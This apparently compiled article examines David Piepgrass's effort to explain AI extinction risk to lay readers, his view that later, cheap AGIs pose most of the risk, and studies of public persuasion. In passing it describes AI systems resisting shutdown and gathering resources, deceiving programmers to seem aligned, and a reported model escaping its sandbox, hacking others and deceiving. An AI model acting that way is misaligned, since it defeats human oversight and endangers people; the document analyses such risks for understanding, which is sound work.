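# David Piepgrass on explaining AI doom arguments to general audiences

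## Who David Piepgrass is and what the record contains

David Piepgrass is a software developer in Canada who posts as DPiepgrass on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum serves a movement whose members try to work out how money and effort can do the most good. LessWrong is a forum about clear reasoning where much of the early debate on the dangers of AI took place. On September 28, 2024, Piepgrass published a short EA Forum post titled "GPT5 won't be what kills us all", which introduces a much longer article on the blogging site Medium. In that article, Piepgrass explains the risks of advanced AI to a general audience. GPT-5 was then the expected next model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

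An AI doom argument is an argument that advanced AI is likely to kill humanity or permanently disempower it. People have made such arguments for more than twenty years, mostly to one another, and have developed a vocabulary that puts newcomers off. Piepgrass left some of that vocabulary out of the article to make it easier to read, but kept the ideas behind it.

### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. A satnav finds a route through a strange city better than most drivers, but it can't help with a letter from the tax office. A competent office assistant can learn to deal with both, and with next month's problem too, and AGI would have that kind of ability. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a ten-point summary of the case for doom, describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains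 do astrophysics, even though evolution never selected anyone for being good at it. People in this debate expect surprises because, in the one example we have, the ability spread far beyond the tasks that shaped it. The summary also predicts that AGI capable of science and engineering would vastly outperform humans at once or very soon, but someone can accept the definition without accepting that prediction.

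The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Suppose a call center pays its staff by the number of calls they close. Some of them will start hanging up on difficult customers. The manager wanted satisfied customers but paid for closed calls, which usually, but not always, mean the customer is satisfied. People who train AI systems also have to reward something they can measure, and they have less chance than the manager of noticing early that it no longer matches what they wanted.

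Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail around the world both start by saving money, and both would rather not fall ill this year. The baker stops saving once the shop is open, but the AI in a doom argument usually keeps gathering resources. The argument in *a casual intro to AI doom and alignment* is that an AI good at pursuing something people don't want will use as many resources as possible to pursue it, including the matter and energy that make up everything people value. Going from "some resources" to "as many as possible" requires also assuming either that the goal can never be finished or that the system keeps using resources to make a finished job a little more certain.

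In the same introduction, the danger comes from the first AI that is good at pursuing a goal, because its goal is very unlikely to be one that people share. This claim rests partly on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. By itself, the thesis shows only that a very capable machine could have a terrible goal. How likely that is depends on how developers train the machine. Piepgrass disagrees with the focus on the first such AI. He thinks most of the danger comes later, if intelligence turns out to be cheap to run.

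People in this debate most often cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's List of Lethalities. Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, posted it as *AGI Ruin* on June 5, 2022, according to the EA Forum's reading list on *AI safety*. In the podcast episode *#7 Noah Topper helps me understand Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hastings-Woodhouse describes it as 43 reasons why humanity is in trouble. Yudkowsky opens by admitting that he tried several times to write a well-organized version and failed, so he offers "a poorly organized list of individual rants" instead.

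### A programmer by trade

Piepgrass's forum profile includes the phrase "earns to give", an effective altruism term for keeping an ordinary job and donating part of the pay rather than working directly for a charity. Piepgrass works in software and, in *Let's make the truth easier to find* (2023), claims about 20 years' experience and the title of chief technology officer, "technically", and describes the work as building high-quality software that doesn't benefit the world in any way. Piepgrass's employer is a small company whose product manages water for the oil and gas industry. Piepgrass estimates having written about three-quarters of the product. Earlier projects include an emulator for the Super Nintendo game console, an on-screen keyboard for the PalmPilot and a GPS navigation system that took traffic into account.

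The unpaid work has been more ambitious. The profile describes an interest in foundational software that free markets don't build because nearly all of the benefit would go to people who never pay for it. For years Piepgrass pursued that interest through Loyc, short for "Language of Your Choice", a set of open-source programming tools. On the project's old home page, Piepgrass listed its purposes, the first of which was to convert source code from one programming language to another, and explained that it was at a very early stage because one person was doing all the work. Loyc did produce working parts, including a preprocessor that adds features to the language C#, a parser generator, which takes the grammar of a language and produces code able to read it, and a notation for writing down the structure of a program without fixing what the program means. PLDB's *LES*, an entry in a catalogue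 of programming languages, credits Piepgrass with creating that notation in 2012. In Loyc's *Enhanced C# for PL Nerds, Part 1 of 4*, Piepgrass hoped to recruit volunteers and gave the real goal as "to unify the computer industry and move it forward". More recently Piepgrass has spoken of Loyc in the past tense and, in one comment posted as DPiepgrass, admits to having lost the enthusiasm for building things alone and without support.

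Two other pursuits are more relevant to explaining AI to strangers. Piepgrass began designing an easier dialect of English that learners could study in stages and speak with each other before moving on to the full language. Piepgrass also spent some years arguing online with people who reject the science of global warming, which is some practice in talking to an audience that doesn't want to be persuaded.

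Piepgrass has had few readers. In a job ad for the company, Piepgrass claims to be "a writer with no audience" and says dull writing may or may not be the reason. Elsewhere, Piepgrass puts the usual audience at very close to zero and mentions having thought of starting a blog called "No one listens to me". As a result, Piepgrass wrote fewer articles and more comments on Twitter and other people's blog posts, which is partly why the record is so scattered.

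None of this is a background in AI research, and Piepgrass doesn't claim one. In a comment about grant funding, Piepgrass says the same of scientific work in general, disclaiming any experience of it. The part of Piepgrass's working life closest to AI is the water-management product's solver, a program that searches for the best plan under a set of constraints. The vacancy notice lists "vibe coding" (having an AI model write code from plain-language instructions) as a welcome skill because Piepgrass doesn't know how to do it. In the discussion under the 2024 post, Piepgrass admits to not having read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that set out the standard case at length, and is unimpressed by the List of Lethalities.

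Piepgrass's programming background probably lets him speak with authority on how software spreads. Someone who has spent decades writing emulators and language converters knows that once one working program exists, other people build their own versions, run them on machines the original developers never had in mind, and change them to suit themselves. That matters for his argument, which depends on a first AGI leading to others. His experience is less useful for understanding what goes on inside an AI system. A parser follows rules that its author wrote and can read, while a language model follows billions of numerical settings produced by training, and nobody can read a goal off them in the same way. His talent for compact code is also a poor guide to the cost of intelligence. He is proud that the company's product takes about 125,000 lines where many developers would have used 500,000,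 but the cost of running a large neural network hardly depends on how many lines of code surround it.

So Piepgrass's word shouldn't count for much on technical points about trained systems. It doesn't need to, since Piepgrass presents the article as a clear explanation of views that other people already hold, and readers can check such an explanation for themselves.

### The texts and their dates

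The earliest relevant text is *Let's make the truth easier to find*, a full-length essay that was on the EA Forum and LessWrong by March 20, 2023. Piepgrass proposes a public website for collecting and weighing evidence. He mentions AGI once, in parentheses, where he is unsure whether giving it better ways of finding the truth would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. The record includes the essay for its material on persuasion.

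The Medium article came next. In the EA Forum post, Piepgrass dates it to "last year", meaning 2023, with small changes afterward, and reports that almost nobody read it at the time. A comment by DPiepgrass mentions "my latest article about AI", illustrated with AI-generated pictures. It doesn't name the article but probably refers to this one. The comment is probably also from 2023, because in a neighboring comment on the profile, apparently from the same conversation about art and utilitarianism, Piepgrass places Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in the previous year. If the 2023 date is right, Piepgrass wrote the article within about a year of ChatGPT's release, when most of its intended readers had only just started to think about AI.

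The EA Forum post of September 28, 2024 takes about a minute to read. In it, Piepgrass briefly explains why he was trying a new audience, gives a synopsis of the argument, and asks readers to judge whether the article does its job. The forum's listing for that day shows three comments and a score of 3, while other posts from the same day scored 136 and 190. One commenter asks whether the article contains any response to the classic case for AI risk, and Piepgrass's reply is the most informative part of the thread. The following sections describe the argument based on the synopsis and the thread, not on the Medium article. A synopsis leaves out most of the steps behind its conclusions, so the article may supply any that seem to be missing.

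Piepgrass also wrote some short posts on LessWrong in 2024. The rest of the record is comments, and the EA Forum profile at one point listed 112 of them. They deal far less with AI than with the war in Ukraine, misinformation, and the defense of utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges actions by how much well-being they produce. In one comment, Piepgrass imagines effective altruists realizing that they have missed half of longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future deserve great weight. They have attended only to catastrophes and neglected choices that become hard to reverse, such as the layout of the typewriter keyboard, which somebody could still have changed in 1910. This complaint is unexpected from someone who has also written at length about the risks of AGI, and it suggests that Piepgrass came to those risks as one worry among several.

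Piepgrass's comments need careful reading because people on the forum often copy a line from the person they are answering and write their reply underneath. Outside the original discussion, the copied line can look like part of the reply. For example, a sentence about finding the stretches of DNA that would "morally enhance humans" appears among Piepgrass's comments, but someone else wrote it. Piepgrass replied that the idea doesn't sound practical.

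In the most important comment here, Piepgrass gives an overall view of where AI is heading. The comment is in the first person and doesn't appear to quote anyone else. After thinking about the question "a fair bit", Piepgrass sees an extremely broad range of outcomes, from human extinction through various dystopias to utopia, or to "utopia" in quotation marks, presumably a world that some of its inhabitants wouldn't call one. Piepgrass adds that many of AI's effects are probably fairly predictable, especially in the near term. Piepgrass advises that people in other fields, such as global health, can think about how AI will affect their own field, but should first learn what broad changes superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate prediction) expect.

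The comment contains no probabilities. A reader could agree with all of it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or nine in ten. Piepgrass is familiar with numerical forecasts, having taken up forecasting as a hobby during the war in Ukraine and commented on the prediction site Metaculus, so the omission may only mean that this was a quick remark in a thread. The synopsis gives no overall probability either. In it, Piepgrass explains where most of the risk comes from, which is compatible with almost any total. By the strict definition, an AI doom argument holds that catastrophe is likely, and Piepgrass doesn't claim that in either place.

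## Why Piepgrass thinks the first AGI is not the main danger

In the synopsis, Piepgrass says he thinks most of the risk lies in the possibility of a low compute-to-intelligence ratio, meaning roughly that intelligence needs little compute to run. He doubts that the first AGI is the most worrying one. He thinks the first AGI leads to others and to competition, which leads people to create more designs and more varied ones.

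The synopsis goes no further than that, so some of these steps are a reconstruction:

1. The first AGI leads to others. (Piepgrass states this.)
2. Competition then produces more designs, and more varied ones. (He states this too.)
3. If a given level of intelligence needs little computing power, many people and organizations can run AGI, including careless and malicious ones. (Reconstruction. Piepgrass names the low ratio as the main source of risk without explaining why.)
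4. Every new design has some chance of being catastrophic, however well the first one behaves. (Reconstruction.)
5. So most of the risk lies in later systems. (Piepgrass puts this more cautiously, as a doubt about the first AGI.)

Other people have argued for most of these steps, and against them.

### What a low ratio means

The compute-to-intelligence ratio for a given level of ability, such as that of a competent office assistant, is the number of chips needed to run one AI system at that level at a useful speed. A low ratio means the system needs few chips. This is easy to get backwards because "low" sounds reassuring.

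Piepgrass gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the world has one million suitable chips. If an AGI needs 10,000 of them, the world can run 100 AGIs at a time. Only large companies and governments own that many chips, so a regulator could identify every operator. If an AGI needs only 10 chips, the world can run 100,000 AGIs, and a business as small as a dentist's office could run one of them.

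The ratio may also change with the level of ability. *Brainstorming slow takeoff*, an unfinished LessWrong story about how AGI might spread, comes with a guess that intelligence normally grows with the logarithm of computing power. Suppose a system's ability is the number of zeros in its chip count. A system on a million chips then scores 6, and doubling that score takes a million times as many chips. If ability grows with the square root of computing power instead, doubling it takes only four times as many. So AGI as capable as an office assistant might be cheap, while a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, might still be very expensive. How worrying a low ratio is depends on which level of ability is cheap.

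Training a model usually costs much more than running it, but someone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, can run the model without paying to train it.

The word "possibility" also matters, because someone can think a low ratio is unlikely and still believe that most of the risk comes from it. Suppose the chance of a low ratio is 30%, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the ratio is low and 2% if it's high. A low ratio then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and a high ratio 1.4, so about four-fifths of the risk comes from the less likely case.

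### More copies and more designs

If each of *n* designs has an independent chance *p* of being catastrophic, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 0.1%, another invented figure. The chance is then about 1% for ten designs and about 63% for 1,000. The first design has a 0.1% chance of being catastrophic, the same as any other. On these numbers, Piepgrass is right that the first AGI is not the main danger.

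The 100,000 cheap AGIs in the earlier example can't go into this formula, though, because they are copies rather than separate designs. If they all run the same model, they share its flaws and count as roughly one design here. People can modify their copies or give them bad instructions, which adds a different kind of danger. But a low ratio doesn't by itself produce 1,000 designs.

*Brainstorming slow takeoff* describes one way that copies of an AGI could lead to new designs. In the story, a cautious company called Axim builds the first AGI, keeps the design secret and bans customers from using it for AGI research. Six months later, a rival, BitWise, finds a different design, which it eventually gets running on phones. Hackers crack the phone version within six weeks of its release. Anyone can then run an AGI unsupervised, and people use the pirated copies to help design new ones. By the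 end of that year, more than a hundred companies announce that they have an AGI, though some are scams and most of the rest rely on leaked technology. The story shows how these events could follow from one another, but it can't show that they're likely. Its pace is slow partly because the aim was a story spanning years that one person could realistically write.

The formula also assumes that the designs fail independently, but real ones wouldn't, because developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and train on much the same text. If 1,000 designs fell into 20 families, and the designs in each family all succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one catastrophe would drop from 63% to about 2%. Piepgrass's point about variety therefore matters, because a thousand near-identical designs would be little more dangerous than one.

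*p* could also change from one design to the next. If developers learned enough from each design to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%, however many they built. If later developers were less careful than the first, which seems likely once AGI is cheap, the total would climb faster than it would with a constant *p*.

### Could the first AGI prevent the rest?

Yudkowsky agrees with Piepgrass that others will follow. In *AGI Ruin*, he estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He argues that weaker and weaker actors, with less and less of the world's computing power, will become able to build AGI, which is very close to Piepgrass's worry about cheap intelligence. Yudkowsky also rejects building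 something weak and harmless and declaring victory, because building a sponge, though very safe, doesn't stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

The ability could spread in many ways. *Is the cat out of the bag* ranks them roughly by importance, starting with the theft, leak or deliberate release of trained models, followed by distillation (training a new model on an existing one's answers) and then cheaper computing. Conference gossip and staff who change employers are near the bottom. The paper estimates that others can reproduce an advance about as soon as they can spend a comparable amount of money, or sooner. *AGI in a vulnerable world*, published by the research group AI Impacts, similarly argues that the big AI organizations couldn't keep their software from a determined and well-funded thief, and that they have a reason to stay open anyway, because secrecy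 makes it harder to recruit.

The leader might still get far ahead of everyone else. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* discusses a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. Even if AI improves gradually, a company could spend a few months or years hoarding its discoveries for its own use. It could also lobby for rules that keep competitors out. But a company that hoards its discoveries gives up the money from selling them, and may lose to rivals that do sell. It also has to worry about spies and defectors. There is still a reasonable chance that somebody gets far enough ahead, so the forecast that the first AGI leads to others could be wrong.

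If it did fail, Piepgrass's conclusion would probably fail too. Yudkowsky thinks the first developers must use their AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he doesn't advocate, is burning every graphics chip in the world. He argues that no AGI weak enough to be safe could do anything like this. An AGI able to prevent all its successors would therefore have to be extremely powerful, which would make the first AGI the main danger after all. Piepgrass's conclusion looks stronger if progress is gradual. According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a pivotal act would be risky or bloody if progress is fairly slow, and AGI will spread if nobody carries one out.

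### Would many systems keep one another in check?

A world with many AGIs might be safer than a world with one. *The polarity problem* compares the two cases. With a single superintelligence, humanity's chance of a safe outcome is roughly the chance that it is aligned. With many, humanity might survive even if alignment often fails, as long as enough systems are aligned. Even if most aren't, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do.

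This is a serious problem for the 63% figure, which assumes that nobody stops a bad design once it exists. With 1,000 independent designs and a 0.1% chance each, the expected number of bad ones is one, facing 999 others. That one would cause a catastrophe only if attack is much easier than defense, which may well be true. Defenders have to prevent every release of an engineered virus, and 999 well-behaved AGIs may not help much after one is out. But the synopsis doesn't include this claim about weapons and defenses.

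If AGI designs share their methods, it is less likely that any of them will cause a catastrophe. But if one does go wrong, the others probably will too, leaving none that can act as a check.

Good alignment wouldn't remove the danger either. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that developers who solve alignment will probably build AGIs that follow human orders. Many such AGIs, serving different people, would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking even though all of them would do better if nobody did. There is no second round in which to punish an attacker, and whoever strikes first probably wins. The argument holds even if every AGI has the same design, because 100,000 copies of a perfectly obedient AGI could have 100,000 different owners. This is probably the best case for taking a low ratio seriously.

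### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Piepgrass seem to disagree most sharply about which system to fear. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that most of the lethality comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Scientists normally solve hard problems by learning from repeated failures, but if a dangerously capable unaligned system kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from the failure. He thinks humanity could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

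But the first critical try needn't involve the first AGI. Yudkowsky calls a try critical when the system is intelligent enough that a failure would kill everybody. His examples include a system that could build deadly nanotechnology and one that could hack enough machines to create something smarter than itself. He accepts that developers can learn many things from weaker systems beforehand. An AGI with the abilities of an office assistant might be one of those weaker systems. If so, the first critical try might come with the fifth or fiftieth design, and Piepgrass and Yudkowsky could both be right.

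The two views do conflict if the first AGI is already at the dangerous level, or improves itself until it gets there. Yudkowsky thinks that a powerful AGI built with current methods would kill everyone with a probability close to 1. If the formula uses 90% instead of 0.1%, the first design carries a 90% risk, the second adds only 9 percentage points, and the next thousand together add about 1. So Piepgrass's conclusion depends on the first AGI being fairly safe, either because it's weak or because its makers are careful.

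Yudkowsky also expects some alignment problems to appear only at higher levels of intelligence. For example, a system might make itself look more aligned than it is to deceive its programmers. A harmless first AGI would therefore be poor evidence that the stronger ones that follow will be safe, which supports Piepgrass's view that the first AGI is not the main danger.

### Prices, open models and GPT-5

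Nobody can measure the compute-to-intelligence ratio of AGI yet, but the prices of existing models give some idea of the trend. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, reports that processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $37.50 on GPT-4, released in March 2023, and $3.44 on GPT-5, released 29 months later. The price fell by about 91% even though GPT-5 is a much better model, with a combined score on leading benchmarks of 69 out of 100, against 25 for GPT-4. The price of matching GPT-4 has presumably fallen further.

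Price is only a rough measure of computing power, because companies choose their own profit margins. Newer models also tend to use more tokens because they work through problems at length before answering, so the cost per task may have fallen less than the cost per token. Even so, the fall in token prices supports Piepgrass's argument.

The evidence for competition is strong as well. Obsolete counts at least 136 newer models that outperform GPT-4 on the same combined score, and describes rivals overtaking one another almost monthly. The evidence for variety is weaker, because most of these are large language models that developers train in broadly similar ways, so they may count as only a handful of designs in the calculation.

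Models with downloadable weights, known as open-weight models, let outsiders run a capable system on their own hardware. If the best of them trailed the best closed models by three months, and that gap persisted up to AGI, anyone with enough hardware could run something comparable about three months after the first developer. It's also trivial to strip the safety features from an open-weight model, as Obsolete points out, and extremely hard to withdraw the weights after publication. When OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, it first tested whether they could help someone make biological weapons and concluded that they might add marginally to what other open models already allowed. Obsolete objects that a long enough series of marginal additions ends with a model that can guide someone through starting a pandemic. The danger would then come from a later release, much as Piepgrass expects.

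The gap could widen when it matters most, because a company whose AI could automate AI research would have a strong incentive to keep it secret and use it to extend its lead, as Obsolete also notes. Outsiders could then learn little about the company's actual lead from a three-month delay between published models.

Piepgrass correctly predicted in the title of his post that GPT-5 wouldn't kill us all. The model came out on August 7, 2025, and Krietzberg (2025), in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, described it as more of an upgrade than a great leap. OpenAI has since replaced it with stronger models. Two days after the release, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". That doesn't follow from GPT-5 being harmless, because Piepgrass had predicted this while arguing that later systems could be very dangerous. Someone who saw no danger in AI at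 all would have made the same prediction, so its success doesn't help anyone choose between the two views.

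## How Piepgrass explains the risk and why arguments fail to persuade

Piepgrass had been debating David Shapiro, an accelerationist (someone who wants AI to advance faster), on the newsletter site Substack, but Shapiro deleted the entire conversation. Piepgrass then brought the article to the EA Forum to "try a friendlier audience". He told readers there that he didn't imagine his perspective was novel and only wanted to explain it in an "engaging, accessible and logical" way.

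Piepgrass relies on the idea of instrumental convergence without naming it, to make the article easy to read. He also leaves the alignment problem implicit, presenting it as a problem of machines that are "too much" like humans.

### Ideas without their names

Beginners can easily follow the idea of instrumental convergence when an explanation leaves out the term. But they then can't look up the term to check the idea, and they may not notice how much the argument depends on the idea. Without instrumental convergence, there's no obvious reason for a machine with a harmless-sounding goal to take resources from people or resist shutdown.

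Piepgrass takes a bigger risk when he describes the machines as too much like humans. Readers have seen ambitious people gather money and power and refuse to give them up, so they can easily imagine a machine doing the same. But in the standard argument, almost any goal leads to this behavior, even in a machine that is very unlike a human. Readers who take Piepgrass's phrase literally might conclude that developers can make the machines safe just by leaving out human drives, or they might expect a humanlike machine to have a conscience.

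Critics often complain that humanlike language about AI misleads the public. To test this, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that picks what people see on sites such as YouTube. Some read about how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions before and after reading. On 12 of the 13 measures, including fear of losing control to AI, the evidence favored little or no difference between the two wordings, and on the other it was inconclusive. That should reassure Piepgrass a little. But the researchers varied only the wording, and "the danger is that machines will be too much like us" is a claim about the world, which could mislead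 people in ways that the word "think" doesn't.

Piepgrass doesn't claim novelty, so he avoids much of the preliminary discussion of who disagrees with whom, but newcomers can't tell which parts of his argument are standard. His emphasis on later systems rather than the first AGI differs from the best-known version of the case, and newcomers could mistake it for the consensus.

The opening caused trouble with at least one reader, an EA Forum commenter who remarked that the article was long and started by talking about consciousness. Piepgrass replied that he had mentioned human consciousness only to help describe an analogy, and hoped nobody had taken it as a statement about machine consciousness. Newcomers can easily suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it "wakes up", and an opening about consciousness invites that mistake before the author can correct it. The standard argument needs only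 a machine that is good at achieving its aims, whether or not it experiences anything.

Still, he had a reason to look for a lively way to introduce the topic. In the discussion of *Adumbrations on AGI from an outsider*, a commenter who makes videos about AI safety argues that the core challenge is staying interesting for long enough to get all the required concepts across. If most people get bored before the writer has covered those concepts, they will never learn some of them. An analogy that needs explaining afterward may be worth using if it keeps them reading.

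### The complaint about the List of Lethalities

The same commenter asked about the classic case for AI risk, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's List of Lethalities as examples. Piepgrass hadn't read *Superintelligence* but expected it to contain "the standard stuff". He had left out Yudkowsky's ideas because he found the list "annoyingly incomplete and unconvincing". He knew of nothing by Yudkowsky that was both clear and complete, and asked readers to point him to anything better.

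Piepgrass had rejected Yudkowsky's list and had not opened Bostrom, the other text the commenter named. He could judge whether the list is well written without reading Bostrom, but his complaint is very little evidence about the classic case as a whole.

Yudkowsky had already conceded much of this. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, he says he gave up on a well-organized version because people have different ideas about why humanity would survive AGI, and each wants a different point addressed first. He also assumes that readers already know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are and why they're true. Anyone who doesn't, he writes, needs "a different introduction than this one". Piepgrass was trying to write roughly that introduction, but someone who went from his article to Yudkowsky's list would not recognize "instrumental convergence" in the preamble as something they had just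 learned.

The assumption partly explains why the argument is incomplete. One LessWrong commenter objected that Yudkowsky takes it for granted that AGI will try to kill everyone and only argues vaguely in that direction. Readers who accept instrumental convergence and orthogonality, the two ideas meant to fill that gap, can supply the missing steps themselves. The 43 points explain why the problem is difficult, but they give readers who accept neither idea no reason to believe it exists.

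In 2024, Jeremy Gillen instead valued the list because it shows readers where they disagree. Some people did use it that way. One reader privately wrote down every disagreement with the list and later compared these notes with a similar set by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. Their disagreements overlapped a good deal. Both objected, for instance, that Yudkowsky plays down how much developers can learn by trial and error on systems too weak to kill everyone. Two experts could hardly have compared their views so precisely after reading a smooth popular essay. But this use of the list is for people who already have views about alignment, and Piepgrass was writing for people who don't.

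A commenter called TAG went further than Piepgrass and inferred that no good argument for extreme doom exists. This inference has some merit. People who believe everyone is about to die have every reason to explain why clearly, so it counts against them if their most famous attempt is a mess.

A poor famous statement is only weak evidence that no good argument exists, though. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that a good argument exists. They think the most famous statement has a 60% chance of being poor even if a good argument exists, and a 95% chance if none does. Finding that the statement is poor should raise their confidence that there is no good argument from 50% to about 61%. The 60% is invented, but it can't be very low, because writing well and being right are different skills.

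TAG's inference also treats one author's text as the best that anyone could do. *The basic case for doom* argues that Yudkowsky's parables, philosophical asides and complex metaphors obscure an argument that takes only a few steps, beginning with the claims that people will build superintelligent AI and that it will have long-term goals. *A path to human autonomy* quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth recommending the *Compendium*, an introduction for nontechnical readers from the AI company Conjecture. Wentworth calls it relatively complete and basically endorses all of it. Piepgrass had asked specifically for something by Yudkowsky, so neither text quite meets his request, but both weaken TAG's case.

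TAG could reply that these texts defend a milder claim than Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. *The basic case for doom* calls the argument "pretty straightforward and plausible". Showing that catastrophe is plausible takes far less than showing that it's almost inevitable, so there could be a good argument for the milder conclusion even if there is none for the extreme one. Readers would have to examine the steps of the arguments to find out whether this is so.

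In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the related complaint that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community. One forum commenter replied that a critic can read several texts and answer the strongest version, as academics do all the time. That's reasonable to ask of people writing a rebuttal, but not of the general reader Piepgrass had in mind, who will probably read one article.

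### Advice from other writers

Linch (2026), an EA Forum writer who reviewed earlier introductions to AI risk before writing one, found six common faults: unnecessary details, overly complex analogies, answers to objections that only insiders would raise, remarks about how the author's argument differs from other people's, a science-fiction tone, and jargon. By this standard, Piepgrass did well to drop the technical terms and leave out his quarrel with Yudkowsky. His consciousness analogy looks complex, however, since he had to explain its purpose.

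Linch admits to still committing three of the six. Linch kept the extraneous details because the article couldn't be made entertaining without them. Piepgrass probably faced the same problem, since he wanted to be both engaging and logical, and the passages that best hold a stranger's attention often add little to the argument.

Another forum writer warns of the opposite danger of shortening an argument's text without thinking about the information in it. For example, a poster made for the campaign group Pause AI was meant to show how AGI differs from a program that only plays chess, but the writer's partner thought it showed an AGI as "an AI which makes a chess AI". The writer recommends imagining that you ask readers to summarize what they've learned, and deciding beforehand which answer would convince you that they had understood.

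Some of Piepgrass's choices do better than others on this test. A reader who answers "whatever the machine wants, it will want resources and won't want to be switched off" has understood instrumental convergence without seeing the phrase. But if the answer is "the machines will be too human", the reader remembers the slogan and has missed the alignment problem.

Piepgrass relied on instinct and conversations with people outside the field, and admits to not having rigorously tested any messages, although other people have.

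### Messages tested on the public

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

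The ranking shows only how the messages compared, so even the one that came last could still have influenced people. Participants also read single statements, and the case for AI doom is especially hard to fit into one, because a bare assertion that AI might kill everyone leaves out the reasoning that could make it believable. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with dangers they can't relate to their own lives, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this happening with AI.

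People who read more than a sentence do change their views. Hou and colleagues gave another 97 participants excerpts from three articles about catastrophic and other large-scale dangers from AI. Afterward, these readers saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence that views changed was overwhelming on the first question (about 147,000 to 1) and strong on the second (about 37 to 1), though these ratios don't measure how much they changed. But the result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, a question much closer to what a doom argument is supposed to establish. The articles may have made people more pessimistic about AI in general without convincing them of the argument.

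Kestin and Soares (2026) asked about doom directly in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote a book on the subject with Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, including the idea that language models might understand human goals better because they learn from human writing, and the audience asked questions afterward. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming nobody stopped the companies building it.

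| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Across all 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. So Yudkowsky's side of the debate can persuade newcomers in an hour of talk and questions. The study has weaknesses: it had no control group, the audience chose to attend and already put the risk at about 50%, and the speaker helped write up the results. The drop in the expert row comes from two people lowering their estimates.

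In a pilot study, Noah C. Wilson got a similar response from a three-minute article built on an analogy about a young business person. After reading it, 52% of participants were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. It seems a plain analogy can make strangers more concerned, at least right after they read it.

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of doom. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, ahead of those about bad new agents. These results are mixed for Piepgrass. His worry about competition between developers seems to fit the first group, but his worry about machines that are too much like humans seems to fit the second. An argument about the dynamics of many agents, which also resembles his case, was among the weakest.

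Warnings from company heads also failed to persuade some people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants used dials to record their reactions as they listened. In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei on catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect but gives no figures. It also changed other parts of the script for that round, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

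Piepgrass wrote his article before that incident. Someone rewriting it now could open with the incident instead of consciousness, and wouldn't have to explain the purpose of the opening afterward.

Campaigners can talk about extinction without drawing attention away from the harm AI does today, according to *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. They were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones, and reading about catastrophe didn't distract them.

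### Why people keep their minds made up

Piepgrass sets out his broader views on persuasion in his writing about other subjects, mainly vaccines, global warming and the war in Ukraine. In the 2023 essay, he describes at length how he tried to persuade his father, then 74, to get vaccinated against Covid. His father had heard that the vaccines had killed 5,000 people. Piepgrass explained that when millions of people get a vaccine, some will die soon afterward by coincidence. His father dismissed this, ignored the follow-up email and later raised the figure to 100,000. Piepgrass sent him *Scout Mindset*, a book about wanting to see things as they are, and his father said its author "overthinks things".

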